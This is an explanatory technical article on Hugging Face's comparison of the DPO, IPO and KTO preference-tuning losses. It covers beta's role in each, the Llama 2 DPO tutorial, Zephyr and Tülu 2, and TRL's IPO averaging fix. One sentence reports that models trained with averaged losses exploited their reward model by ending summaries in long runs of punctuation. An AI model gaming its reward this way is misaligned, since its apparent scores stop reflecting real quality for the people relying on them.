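# Hugging Face's comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO for preference tuning

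## How do DPO, IPO and KTO work, and what does beta do in each?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) are methods of preference tuning, the stage of training in which a language model learns to favour responses that people, or another model, judged better. This stage normally follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. In January 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and maintains software for training them, compared the three methods in a blog post called "Preference Tuning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization Methods". Its researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models at ten values of a setting called beta, and scored the results on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat in which GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. All three methods have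 a beta, but its role differs somewhat between them.

### From a reward model to DPO

Preference tuning usually uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The current edition of *DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's manual for the DPO component of its open-source training library TRL, gives a minimal example. The prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green", though real responses can be several paragraphs long.

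Before DPO, the standard way to use such pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the procedure. Developers start from an SFT model, sample pairs of answers from it and ask people which answer is better. They fit a second network, the reward model, to those judgements, so that it gives a score to any response. Then the language model writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher. A penalty for drifting away from the SFT model goes into the same objective, because the reward model is only accurate on text like the text it was fitted to, and because without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. In symbols, training looks for the model π that achieves

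$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, r is the response's score, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that training started from. All three methods use the log-ratio, which is a response's log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio over responses that the trained model itself generates, and it measures how far that model has drifted from the reference model. Beta sets the strength of the penalty on this drift.

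RLHF works, but it is often unstable and requires several models at once and constant sampling. Rafailov and colleagues showed algebraically that neither the reward model nor the sampling is necessary.

They begin by solving the objective on paper. Moving the penalty inside the average and collecting everything under one logarithm turns the objective into a constant minus beta times a KL divergence, this time between π and the reference model reweighted by reward. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best model is the reweighted reference itself:

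$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), so the reward r changes the probabilities a lot when beta is small and only a little when it is large. Z(x) rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. Calculating Z(x) means summing over every possible response, which takes far too much computation, so the formula had been hard to use in practice.

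The next step is to solve the same equation for the reward. With ℓ* for the log-ratio of this best model, the result is:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward is beta times the log-ratio. That term then drops out, thanks to the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for choices between two options. Under it, the probability that people prefer y_w to y_l is σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference in rewards matters, and Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt. What remains is beta times the margin m, the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one:

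$$m = \ell(x,y_w) - \ell(x,y_l)$$

Here y_w is the chosen response, y_l the rejected one, and ℓ the log-ratio under the model in training. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta m)$$

DPO needs four log-probabilities for each preference pair, and developers can compute the two from the reference model in advance. When Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose its summary over the human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF at its best setting. The largest model they tested had 6 billion parameters.

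The gradient of this loss raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's, with a weight of σ(−βm) on each pair. The weight is near 1 when the model has the pair badly in the wrong order and falls towards 0 as the margin grows. The smaller beta is, the larger the margin must be before the weight becomes small. For the model to imply a 90% chance that people prefer the chosen response, the margin must reach about 22 at beta 0.1, and about 220 at beta 0.01.

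Rafailov and colleagues set beta to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, and said they had not meaningfully tuned it. A 2024 edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range. Lambert writes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that the best value depends on the model and the data. That is a good reason to try many values before ranking methods.

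The loss depends only on the margin, so beta does not determine the probability of any single response. Training can reduce the loss by making both responses less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. Lambert illustrates this in *Lecture 6*, the matching course lecture, with a run on Olmo, a 1-billion-parameter model, where the margin widened while the chosen response's log-probability could still drift down. According to Hugging Face, DPO typically widens the margin by suppressing the rejected response.

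### IPO: a margin with a finite target

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO's penalty for drift fails when preferences are close to unanimous. The Bradley-Terry model converts a preference probability into a reward gap by taking its log-odds, which have no upper limit. At a beta of 0.1, a response that 90% of people prefer requires a margin of 22. The margin rises to 46 at 99% and 69 at 99.9%. At 100% it is infinite whatever the value of beta, so the optimal model gives the losing response a probability of zero.

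People are rarely unanimous, but a dataset can easily make them look that way. If 80% of people would prefer one response, a few labels for that pair may well all agree, and a single label has nothing to conflict with. DPO's loss on such a pair has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows. Beta then controls how quickly the push to widen the margin fades, and the final margin depends on when training ends. Lambert describes DPO as stepping to a fixed distance from the reference model, set by beta and the dataset, but this fits only data whose labels conflict enough to make the best margin finite.

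RLHF has some accidental protection against this. In practice the reward model underfits, so its scores stay finite even where unanimous labels would imply infinite ones, and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. Azar and colleagues point out that DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model, though they acknowledge that early stopping can supply some of it.

Their own remedy is to optimise the preference probability itself instead of its log-odds. (Leaving the probability untransformed is the "identity" in IPO's name.) A probability cannot exceed 1, so the reward for unanimity has a ceiling. For two responses that the data sample equally often, the best margin becomes (p − ½)/β, where p is the share of people who prefer the winner. At beta 0.1 that is 4 for a 90% preference, 4.9 for 99% and 5 for unanimity. The loss for one pair is a squared error:

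$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Azar and colleagues write τ where this formula has β. The factor of a half comes from their use of each pair in both orders. One order has a target of 1/β and the other a target of 0, and the squared error is smallest halfway between them. Some versions of the loss include an extra scale factor. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives it as (βm − ½)², which is smallest at the same value of m. IPO can either sum the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, as DPO does, or average them.

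In IPO, beta sets the target margin, and halving beta doubles that target. If a pair's margin exceeds the target, IPO's loss pushes it back down, which DPO's loss never does.

The experiments behind this are tiny. In one, Azar and colleagues used three abstract actions and three recorded preferences that ranked them, and trained for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds. DPO converged on always picking the top action at every penalty strength they tried. When the penalty was strong, IPO stayed near the reference policy, which gave each action equal probability. They left testing on language models to future work. Their argument is about the policies the two losses eventually converge to. A chat model that trains briefly, with parameters shared across thousands of prompts, may never get near the extreme policy that DPO reached here.

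IPO's target is the same for every pair, no matter how strongly the reference model prefers the rejected response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that zero loss can therefore leave a pair in the wrong order. For example, suppose the reference model's log-probability is 8 higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one. At beta 0.1, IPO reaches zero loss after closing 5 of those 8, when the rejected response is still about 20 times as likely as the chosen one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that both IPO and DPO control the ratio between the two responses' probabilities without requiring either probability to stay near its reference value.

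### KTO: learning without pairs

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, do without pairs altogether. Their method needs single responses with a label of good or bad. They describe such data as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences, and it is easy to see why. A preference takes two responses to the same prompt and a judge who reads both, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-up under one answer has already produced a usable label. Developers who own a dataset of n pairs can still use it, by splitting it into n good and n bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this conversion naive, and it plainly can mislead, since a response can lose a comparison and still be good. (TRL also offered a paired loss under KTO's name, which Hugging Face calls highly simplified.)

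With no rejected response to measure against, KTO needs another baseline. It borrows one from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes: as gains or losses relative to a reference point, with losses weighing more. With ℓ again standing for a response's log-ratio, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(\ell - z_0))\big] & \text{for a good response} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \ell))\big] & \text{for a bad response} \end{cases}$$

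The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, which measures how far the trained model has drifted overall. A good response counts as a gain only if its log-probability rises by more than z₀. If training makes a good response more likely in a crude way that also makes other text more likely, z₀ also rises and the loss hardly improves.

Computing z₀ exactly would mean sampling from the model throughout training, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it. Within each small batch, they match every prompt with a response that belongs to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative result with zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased, but it takes little compute. No gradient flows through it. Removing z₀ lowered their model's scores by about 4 points on both the maths test GSM8K and the reasoning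 test BIG-Bench Hard.

The weights λ_D and λ_U, for desirable and undesirable responses, are both 1 by default. Their main use is to correct an imbalance in the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the ratio of λ_D × (number of desirable examples) to λ_U × (number of undesirable examples) between 1 and 1.5. If there are ten undesirable examples for each desirable one and λ_U is 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. With this weighting, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO outperformed its DPO counterpart even after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples.

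In KTO, beta sets the steepness of the value curve, or risk aversion in prospect theory's terms. A higher beta makes the curve flatten sooner, so further gains count for less and training does less to move the model away from the reference, much as in DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest 0.1 as a default, 0.01 to 0.1 for a model that has already had SFT on the same data, and up to 0.5 for a reference model that is already strong. They also warn that the best DPO settings, including beta, may not be the best for KTO. In their runs on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter SFT model, the best beta depended on the benchmark. GSM8K scores were 54.0 at beta 0.01, 53.5 at 0.1 and 45.0 at 0.5, while BIG-Bench Hard scores were 49.8, 52.6 and 51.8.

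### One example through all three losses

If a pair's margin reaches 10, the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one are about 22,000 times what they were under the reference model. Small changes per token can produce a ratio this large because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If the whole margin came from a chosen response of 200 tokens, each token would on average be only about 5% more likely than under the reference model.

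For KTO, take a single response with a log-ratio of 10, a reference point of 2 and both weights at 1.

| Beta | DPO loss | DPO push left, compared with a margin of 0 | IPO target margin | IPO's effect on the margin | KTO loss if good | KTO loss if bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.644 | 95% | 50 | widens it | 0.480 | 0.520 |
| 0.1 | 0.313 | 54% | 5 | narrows it | 0.310 | 0.690 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 1% | 1 | narrows it | 0.018 | 0.982 |

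DPO's loss starts at 0.693 when the margin is zero. At beta 0.01, a margin of 10 barely reduces the loss, and the pair still pushes the model away from the reference with 95% of its initial strength. At 0.1 the push has roughly halved, and at 0.5 it has almost disappeared. (These comparisons leave out a constant factor of beta in the gradient, most of which the usual optimisers cancel by rescaling.) With IPO at beta 0.1, the same margin is 5 above its target, so the loss is 25 and the next step reduces the margin, which DPO doesn't do at any beta. At 0.01 the margin is 40 below IPO's target, so IPO pushes the model away from the reference, as DPO does.

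KTO compares 10 with the baseline of 2 and so treats the response as 8 above it. If the label is good and beta is 0.1, the loss is 1 − σ(0.8), or about 0.31. If the label is bad, the loss is 0.69, and training makes the response less likely. With beta at 0.5, a bad response has a loss of 0.982 out of a possible 1, but the curve is so flat there that the corrective push is only about 7% of its maximum. DPO would put nearly full weight on a pair that far out of order. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the flat stretch by arguing that real feedback is noisy, so an example whose label conflicts this strongly with the model's score may be mislabeled. They acknowledge that training with KTO can also skip over hard examples the model needed to learn from, and suggest a lower beta and more passes through the data where that happens.

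## What did the 2023 Llama 2 tutorial teach, and how much did it spread DPO?

Hugging Face dates its tutorial "Fine-tune Llama 2 with DPO" to 8 August 2023. That was ten weeks after Rafailov and colleagues released the DPO paper and five months before Hugging Face compared DPO with IPO and KTO. The tutorial trains the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's family of open-weight models, on material from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The finished model's description page, *Stack-Llama-2*, lists programming, mathematics and physics among the model's subjects. The model was partly a demonstration that a language model can learn to write the kind of answer that Stack Exchange users rate highly.

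### A shorter version of StackLLaMA

The tutorial adapted StackLLaMA, a guide to training Meta's first LLaMA model with RLHF that Hugging Face had published on 5 April 2023. StackLLaMA describes human feedback as complex and expensive to gather, so the guide instead used data from Stack Exchange, where users had already voted on each other's answers.

StackLLaMA followed the standard RLHF sequence of SFT, reward modeling and reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The DPO tutorial keeps SFT and replaces the other two stages with one round of training on recorded preference pairs.

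TRL's PPO trainer also required a language model with a value head, an extra output that estimates future reward. The DPO trainer accepts an ordinary language model, according to an early edition of Hugging Face's manual. A developer who could already run SFT had little new to learn. In *RLHF progress*, an issue of his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert puts the core addition to existing training code at four to six lines.

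### What the script does

The tutorial's script, `dpo_llama2.py`, is short enough that *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) Training Note* (Clay, 2024) reprints it in full, in a version from around the end of 2023. It takes an SFT checkpoint and a set of Stack Exchange questions, each with a better and a worse answer. It copies the questions and answers into the three fields that the DPO trainer uses: `prompt`, `chosen` and `rejected`. The prompt has "Question:" before the question and "Answer:" after it, so that the natural continuation is an answer. A question with several answers can supply several pairs with the same prompt, according to Hugging Face's manual.

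The script next discards any pair in which the prompt plus either answer is longer than 1,024 characters, although the same setting limits tokens elsewhere in the script. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so the model trains only on exchanges of up to about 250 tokens.

Before preparing the data, the script loads two copies of the SFT checkpoint, one to train and one to keep frozen as the reference model. It passes both to `DPOTrainer` with the data, the length limits and beta, which defaults to 0.1. A single call to `train()` then runs the training.

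For a developer with one graphics card, the main obstacle is memory. According to Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, ordinary training of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 70 GB before any intermediate results, because each parameter needs two bytes for its weight and eight for the optimiser's records. The Llama 2 tutorial's script avoids most of this by freezing the weights and storing them in 4 bits each, which shrinks a copy of the model to about 3.5 GB. It trains only low-rank adapters (LoRA), pairs of thin matrices whose product the model adds to a frozen weight matrix. Full training adjusts all 16.8 million entries of a typical 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix in Llama 2 7B, whereas an adapter of rank 8, the script's setting, has 65,536 entries.

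Clay expected the two copies to share memory, since the reference model is the trained model with its adapters switched off, and was puzzled that they didn't. They didn't because the script in the listing explicitly loads a second full copy. Even so, the savings are large enough for home hardware. *Scripts for fine-tuning Llama 2 using the Hugging Face TRL library*, a community project, runs both SFT and DPO on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models with a single RTX 4090, a gaming card.

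Training adapters over 4-bit weights, a combination known as QLoRA, can reduce quality. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested it for SFT on Llama 2 7B using AlpacaEval. In this benchmark, GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The QLoRA version won 56.1% of comparisons, and the version with all its weights trained won 73.9%. Because of results like this, they didn't try QLoRA for DPO, so the size of the loss there is unclear.

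By default, the script trains for 1,000 steps, using 16 pairs per graphics card at each step, and evaluates the model every 100 steps on up to 1,000 held-out pairs. The trainer reports the loss and a "reward" for each response, which is beta times its log-ratio. Both rewards start at zero because the model and its reference start out identical. Developers can then track the gap between the rewards and how often the chosen response has the higher one. The rewards themselves may fall, which Interconnects calls normal. This makes sense because DPO's loss depends only on the gap. The script computes all these numbers on answers that Stack Exchange users wrote and never has the model write its own, so the results can look good even if the chatbot hasn't improved.

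### Who used the code

Some developers started from this script. Clay used it to begin DPO training on another model, and it has been adapted for Gaudi 2, an AI chip from Intel. But much more of the visible reuse is of TRL's trainer. The chip company Cerebras credits TRL's trainer file as the basis for its own DPO code in *Source code for modelzoo.common.pytorch.model_utils.DPOLoss*. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* uses the trainer to show what developers can do with preference data. *Fine-tune Mistral-7b with Direct Preference Optimization* applies it to a different model, with the same supporting libraries for adapters and 4-bit weights. *RLHF in 2024 with DPO & Hugging Face*, published in January 2024, is another walkthrough for a single graphics card.

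The tutorial probably doesn't account for all of DPO's spread, since a developer could easily have learned DPO from TRL without seeing the Llama 2 post. TRL's DPO trainer had its own manual, and in an early edition Hugging Face referred readers to a script other than the tutorial's for a detailed example.

### Zephyr and the autumn of 2023

The timing also gives reason to doubt that the tutorial made DPO popular. When DPO appeared, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open models, and Lambert says it took until about autumn 2023 for people to find the right data and settings. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert singles out "surprisingly low learning rates" as the missing setting and credits a model called Zephyr with starting DPO's wide adoption that October, about two months after the tutorial came out.

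Zephyr is a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Hugging Face. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (*Zephyr*, 2023) built it on Mistral 7B, a stronger base model than Llama 2 7B, and trained it with SFT on about 200,000 synthetic conversations. For DPO they used UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four model-written responses that GPT-4 had graded for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They used the highest-graded response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, partly to make the task harder than always using the worst. They trained all the weights, without adapters, and runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 data-centre GPUs.

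Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times as large that Meta had trained with RLHF on a great deal of human feedback, scored 6.86. In separate, shorter runs, Tunstall and colleagues estimated how much of the gain came from DPO. The model scored 6.64 after SFT alone and 7.00 after one pass of DPO. More SFT on UltraFeedback's best responses lowered the score to 6.19, so the improvement didn't come from merely imitating good answers. DPO without SFT scored 4.76.

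Training accuracy was perfect after one pass through the data, which looks like the overfitting Azar and colleagues had warned about, but MT-Bench scores didn't fall with further training. The final model was trained for three passes. Interconnects doubts that the extra passes changed much, since differences this size are often within MT-Bench's noise. Another problem with the headline score is that GPT-4 graded both the training data and the test. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour models trained on its own output.

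Ivison and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, soon applied Zephyr's recipe to three sizes of Llama 2 for a suite of models called Tülu 2. They copied Zephyr's hyperparameters and were surprised that these worked even at 70 billion parameters, where training took about seven days. DPO raised the largest model's MT-Bench score from 7.49 to 7.89, the best of any open model at the time. But it lowered the same model's score on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, from 53.6 to 35.8, probably because the training data were mostly in English.

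| | Tutorial script | Zephyr | Tülu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B |
| Preference data | Stack Exchange | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback |
| What DPO trains | Rank-8 adapters | All weights | All weights |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 |
| Beta | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Length of DPO training | 1,000 steps | 3 passes | 3 passes |
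| Software | TRL | TRL | EasyLM |

Beta is the same in all three, but the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, differs by a factor of a thousand. This is partly because adapters usually need a higher rate than full training. A later Zephyr configuration for QLoRA, which a participant in a Hugging Face workshop quotes in *Fine-tune a SFT model with direct preference optimization (DPO) Notebook*, is a closer comparison. Its learning rate is 0.000005, still a hundred times lower than the tutorial's. According to Interconnects, 0.0003 is a common default in machine learning, so the tutorial's rate was unremarkable at the time. Anyone who ran the script unchanged would not have tried the low learning rate that Lambert thinks mattered most.

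How much the low learning rate mattered is less certain. Ivison and colleagues say that stable and effective DPO training required it, but neither they nor Tunstall and colleagues publish a comparison of different rates. The data may also have mattered. In *Life after DPO*, Lambert (2024) presents preliminary results in which DPO improved a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model more with UltraFeedback than with Anthropic's HH dataset, a collection of human judgements with a reputation for noise. Lambert co-authored both the Zephyr and Tülu 2 papers, so this is a participant's history of DPO, although the dates and published settings support it.

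The tutorial offered working code, and that code is connected to Zephyr. Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr with TRL, and one of them, Kashif Rasul, contributed the library's DPO method, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. But people who worked on TRL hardly needed a tutorial to use it. Zephyr added a strong result and a set of hyperparameters that others could reuse without the code. Ivison and colleagues used Zephyr's data and hyperparameters in EasyLM, a separate training framework.

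Even with Zephyr's recipe, the tutorial's model might not have scored impressively on MT-Bench. When Ivison and colleagues used the recipe on Llama 2 7B, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 73.9% to 85.1%, but the MT-Bench score went from 6.30 to 6.27. Zephyr, built on the same-sized Mistral 7B, reached 7.34. The two models also had different SFT data, but according to Interconnects, Mistral is almost certainly the better base model at this scale, and it probably accounts for some of DPO's breakthrough.

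## What did the January 2024 comparison test, and what did it find?

The Llama 2 tutorial, Zephyr and Tülu 2 all used a beta of 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues had chosen with little tuning. In January 2024 Hugging Face tested other values and compared DPO with IPO and KTO. Its code page, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, lists two models, three losses and ten values of beta, which makes 60 training runs.

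### The 60 runs

In half of the runs, Hugging Face trained Zephyr's SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback. These runs nearly repeat Zephyr's own DPO stage, but with the loss and beta varied. In the other half, it trained OpenHermes-2.5, a chat model from the developer Teknium, on preference pairs from OpenOrca that Intel had published as orca_dpo_pairs. Hugging Face describes this dataset, like UltraFeedback, as AI feedback, so neither half of the experiment relied on human judges. Both models derive from Mistral 7B, so the experiment covers only one base model.

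The researchers tested beta at 0.01 and from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They added 0.01 because they had found that such a tiny value "can be effective" in certain configurations. The grid has few small values. For DPO, the margin at which the model implies a 90% chance of preferring the chosen response is 220 at beta 0.01, 22 at 0.1, 11 at 0.2 and 2.4 at 0.9. Eight of the ten values give margins from 11 down to 2.4, and none gives a margin between 220 and 22. A method that does best at 0.01 might do better still at 0.03 or 0.003.

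The learning rate stayed fixed while beta varied. The published script starts each combination once and sets no random seed on the command line, so each score comes from a single run. It also launches the jobs with DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, which splits a model across several GPUs. This suggests that the runs trained all the weights and not just adapters. Zephyr's DPO runs took two to four hours on 16 GPUs, so 60 runs of that size would take roughly 2,000 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Using three seeds and three learning rates for each combination would have taken nine times as much compute.

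### What the scores showed

The ranking of the methods depended on the model. In March 2024, Argilla reproduced Hugging Face's charts of MT-Bench scores and reported that IPO did well on Zephyr, but that this result did not hold for OpenHermes. Argilla called the outcome inconclusive and asked for more experiments.

Hugging Face corrected its IPO code after first releasing it. Argilla was probably describing the corrected results, since it tells readers to use TRL's development version for IPO because of "a discrepancy".

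It is hard to tell why the results differed between the two models, because each was trained on a different dataset. Zephyr's checkpoint had been through SFT only, and earlier runs had shown that it had room to improve. OpenHermes was already a popular finished chat model and may have had less to gain. But the OpenOrca pairs may also have been less informative than UltraFeedback. Training each model on both datasets would have separated these explanations, but it would have required another 60 runs.

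One practical finding was that a beta of 0.01, a tenth of DPO's usual default, can be effective. In their slide deck *Aligning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Tunstall and Beeching of Hugging Face advise developers to test betas from 0.01 to 1.0 and link to the comparison for more detail. They also recommend a learning rate roughly a hundred times smaller than for SFT.

It makes sense to tune beta and the learning rate together. At a beta of 0.01, DPO's loss does little to keep the model near its reference, so how far the model moves depends mostly on the size and number of training steps. A beta of 0.01 that works well at one learning rate could easily let the model move too far at a higher one.

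### The IPO correction

TRL added IPO and KTO in the same update, *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer enhancements*, which described IPO as giving "better generalization". The release notes for TRL 0.7.11 then announced a fix to the IPO loss, "leading to consistent results" in the newest experiments. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac et al., 2024) links the key change to a particular code revision. TRL's IPO loss now averages the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, while the DPO loss adds them up.

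This may look like a detail of bookkeeping, but it changes what beta means by a factor of hundreds. With the sum, IPO pulls the margin m towards 1/(2β). With the average, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO, averaged}} = \left(\frac{\ell(x,y_w)}{T_w} - \frac{\ell(x,y_l)}{T_l} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

where T_w and T_l are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses, and ℓ is still the log-ratio of a whole response. Suppose both responses have T tokens. The first two terms become m/T, and the loss is zero when

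$$m = \frac{T}{2\beta} = \frac{1}{2(\beta/T)}$$

Summed IPO would have this target at a beta of β/T. For two 200-token responses, averaged IPO at a beta of 0.5 has the same target as summed IPO at 0.0025, a quarter of the smallest beta in Hugging Face's grid.

| Beta | Target margin, summed IPO | Target margin, averaged IPO, 200 tokens | Summed beta with the same target as averaged IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
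| 0.01 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 200 | 0.0025 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 111 | 0.0045 |

The second and third columns don't overlap. The loosest summed setting has a target of 50, and the tightest averaged setting has a target of 111. The two sets of targets stay separate for any pair of equal-length responses longer than 90 tokens, which is not long for a chatbot's answer. For such pairs, no beta in the grid could have made the old code match the new.

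The table also suggests how the summed version could make IPO look bad. At beta 0.5, IPO's target margin for a pair of 200-token responses is 1. If the whole margin comes from the chosen response, the probability of each of its tokens has to change by only about half a percent on average. Nine of the ten betas in the grid give targets of 5 or less. DPO is much more permissive at the same beta, since it implies a 90% preference at a margin more than four times IPO's target and still rewards larger margins beyond that. A developer comparing the two losses at equal betas would have been comparing a model kept close to the reference model with one allowed to move further from it.

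The correction reverses the imbalance. At beta 0.01, the target for averaged IPO is a gap of 50 in average log-probability per token. The chosen response can contribute little to that gap because no token's probability can exceed 1, so the model would have to make the rejected response's tokens extremely unlikely. Training will normally end long before then, so in practice the finite target, which was IPO's main purpose, is too far away to restrain training.

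Averaged IPO should therefore train nearly the same model at beta 0.01 as at beta 0.1. Take a 200-token pair whose margin has grown to 50, or 0.25 per token. The loss still pushes on this pair with 99.5% of its initial strength at beta 0.01, and with 95% at beta 0.1. The overall scale of the loss also differs between the two settings, but the usual optimisers largely cancel such differences. If the two models' MT-Bench scores differ noticeably, much of the difference is probably noise. The target doesn't weaken the push much until near the top of the grid, where at beta 0.9 the push on this pair has fallen to 55%.

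Version 0.7.11 fixed other faults in the DPO trainer, including one in its padding and one that involved Mistral models and FlashAttention 2, a faster way of computing attention. Both of Hugging Face's models were based on Mistral. The notes don't connect these faults with the comparison, but the averaging may not explain every change between the old and new runs.

### Does IPO call for an average?

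In a 2025 edition of its manual, Hugging Face states that IPO averages the log-probabilities "as per the paper". Grinsztajn and colleagues, who include the IPO paper's first author, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, disagree. They point out that the paper reported no experiments on language models and never discussed whether to average.

On a plain reading, the paper's formula calls for summing the log-probabilities of the tokens. It uses the probability of a whole response, which a language model computes by multiplying the token probabilities, and this is equivalent to adding their logarithms. TRL's original code therefore followed the published formula, whatever IPO's creators intended for language models, so calling the sum a bug is slightly unfair to the code.

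There is still a practical reason to average log-ratios over tokens. Log-ratios tend to grow with length, so a single target for the sum requires a much larger change per token in short responses than in long ones. SFT normally averages over tokens as well. But Grinsztajn and colleagues note that DPO and IPO aren't linear in the log-probabilities, and that it "is not clear" how to introduce an average soundly. Dividing by length inside a squared or logistic loss produces a different objective, which would still have to be worked out.

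They supply a derivation of their own. First they replace the reference model's probability for each response with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, rescaled so that the total is one. Next they solve the standard problem of maximising reward with a penalty for drift, using this length-adjusted reference. Finally they reverse the adjustment to get back to an ordinary language model. The reward that corresponds to the resulting model is

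$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\,\ell(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The last term depends only on the prompt and cancels between the two responses, as it does in DPO. What remains is the averaged loss.

Averaging treats length evenly per token, but it has the drawback of giving long responses more room to move away from the reference model. Rearranging the formula gives a log-ratio of |y| × (r/β − log Z(x)), so if two responses to the same prompt have the same reward but one is twice as long, the best model changes the longer one's log-probability by twice as much.

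Averaging over tokens can reverse which response in a pair has the higher log-ratio. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and a log-ratio of −6, and the rejected one has 100 tokens and a log-ratio of −5, the summed margin is −1, so the model has moved in the wrong direction. But the per-token log-ratios are −0.02 and −0.05, so the averaged margin is positive. Rescaling beta can reproduce the target of the averaged loss only when the two responses have the same length.

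Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the summed and averaged versions of DPO and IPO by training Llama 2 7B to summarise Reddit posts, and scored the summaries with a reward model. The best beta for IPO was 0.01 with the sum and 0.3 with the average. For DPO, it was 0.1 with the sum and 3 with the average. Their main text describes the gap as tenfold, but these values, from their appendix, differ by a factor of 30. The summaries were mostly about 40 to 60 tokens long, so the β/T rule predicts a factor of about 40 to 60. A factor of 30 is close to that, given that they tried values about three times apart. If an averaged beta of 0.3 also suited 200-token chat answers, the matching summed beta would be 0.0015, far outside Hugging Face's grid.

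Models trained with the averaged losses learned more slowly, reached higher rewards for a while and then settled at about the same level as those trained with the summed losses. They were also more prone to exploit the reward model, writing summaries that ended in long runs of punctuation. Before that began, they earned higher rewards than the summed-loss models for summaries of the same length. The reward model agreed with only about 72% of held-out human preferences, so small differences in its scores don't mean much. Still, these results don't suggest that IPO needs averaging any more than DPO does.

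That is a problem for the corrected comparison, in which IPO uses the average and DPO uses the sum. If IPO beats DPO there, the cause may be either the squared loss or the averaging. Hugging Face's current manual lists a length-normalised version of DPO's loss, `sigmoid_norm`, which a developer could use to separate the two effects.

### How much the scores can separate the methods

MT-Bench scores are noisy, as Interconnects had already warned about Zephyr's runs. Choosing the best of ten runs also biases the result upward. If beta made no difference and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of ten would still beat the average run by about 0.15. Each method had ten runs, so this bias doesn't favour one over another, but it exaggerates the gain over the starting model and makes the "best beta" for any method look more meaningful than it is. Repeating just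 the winning runs with a few new seeds would have helped a lot.

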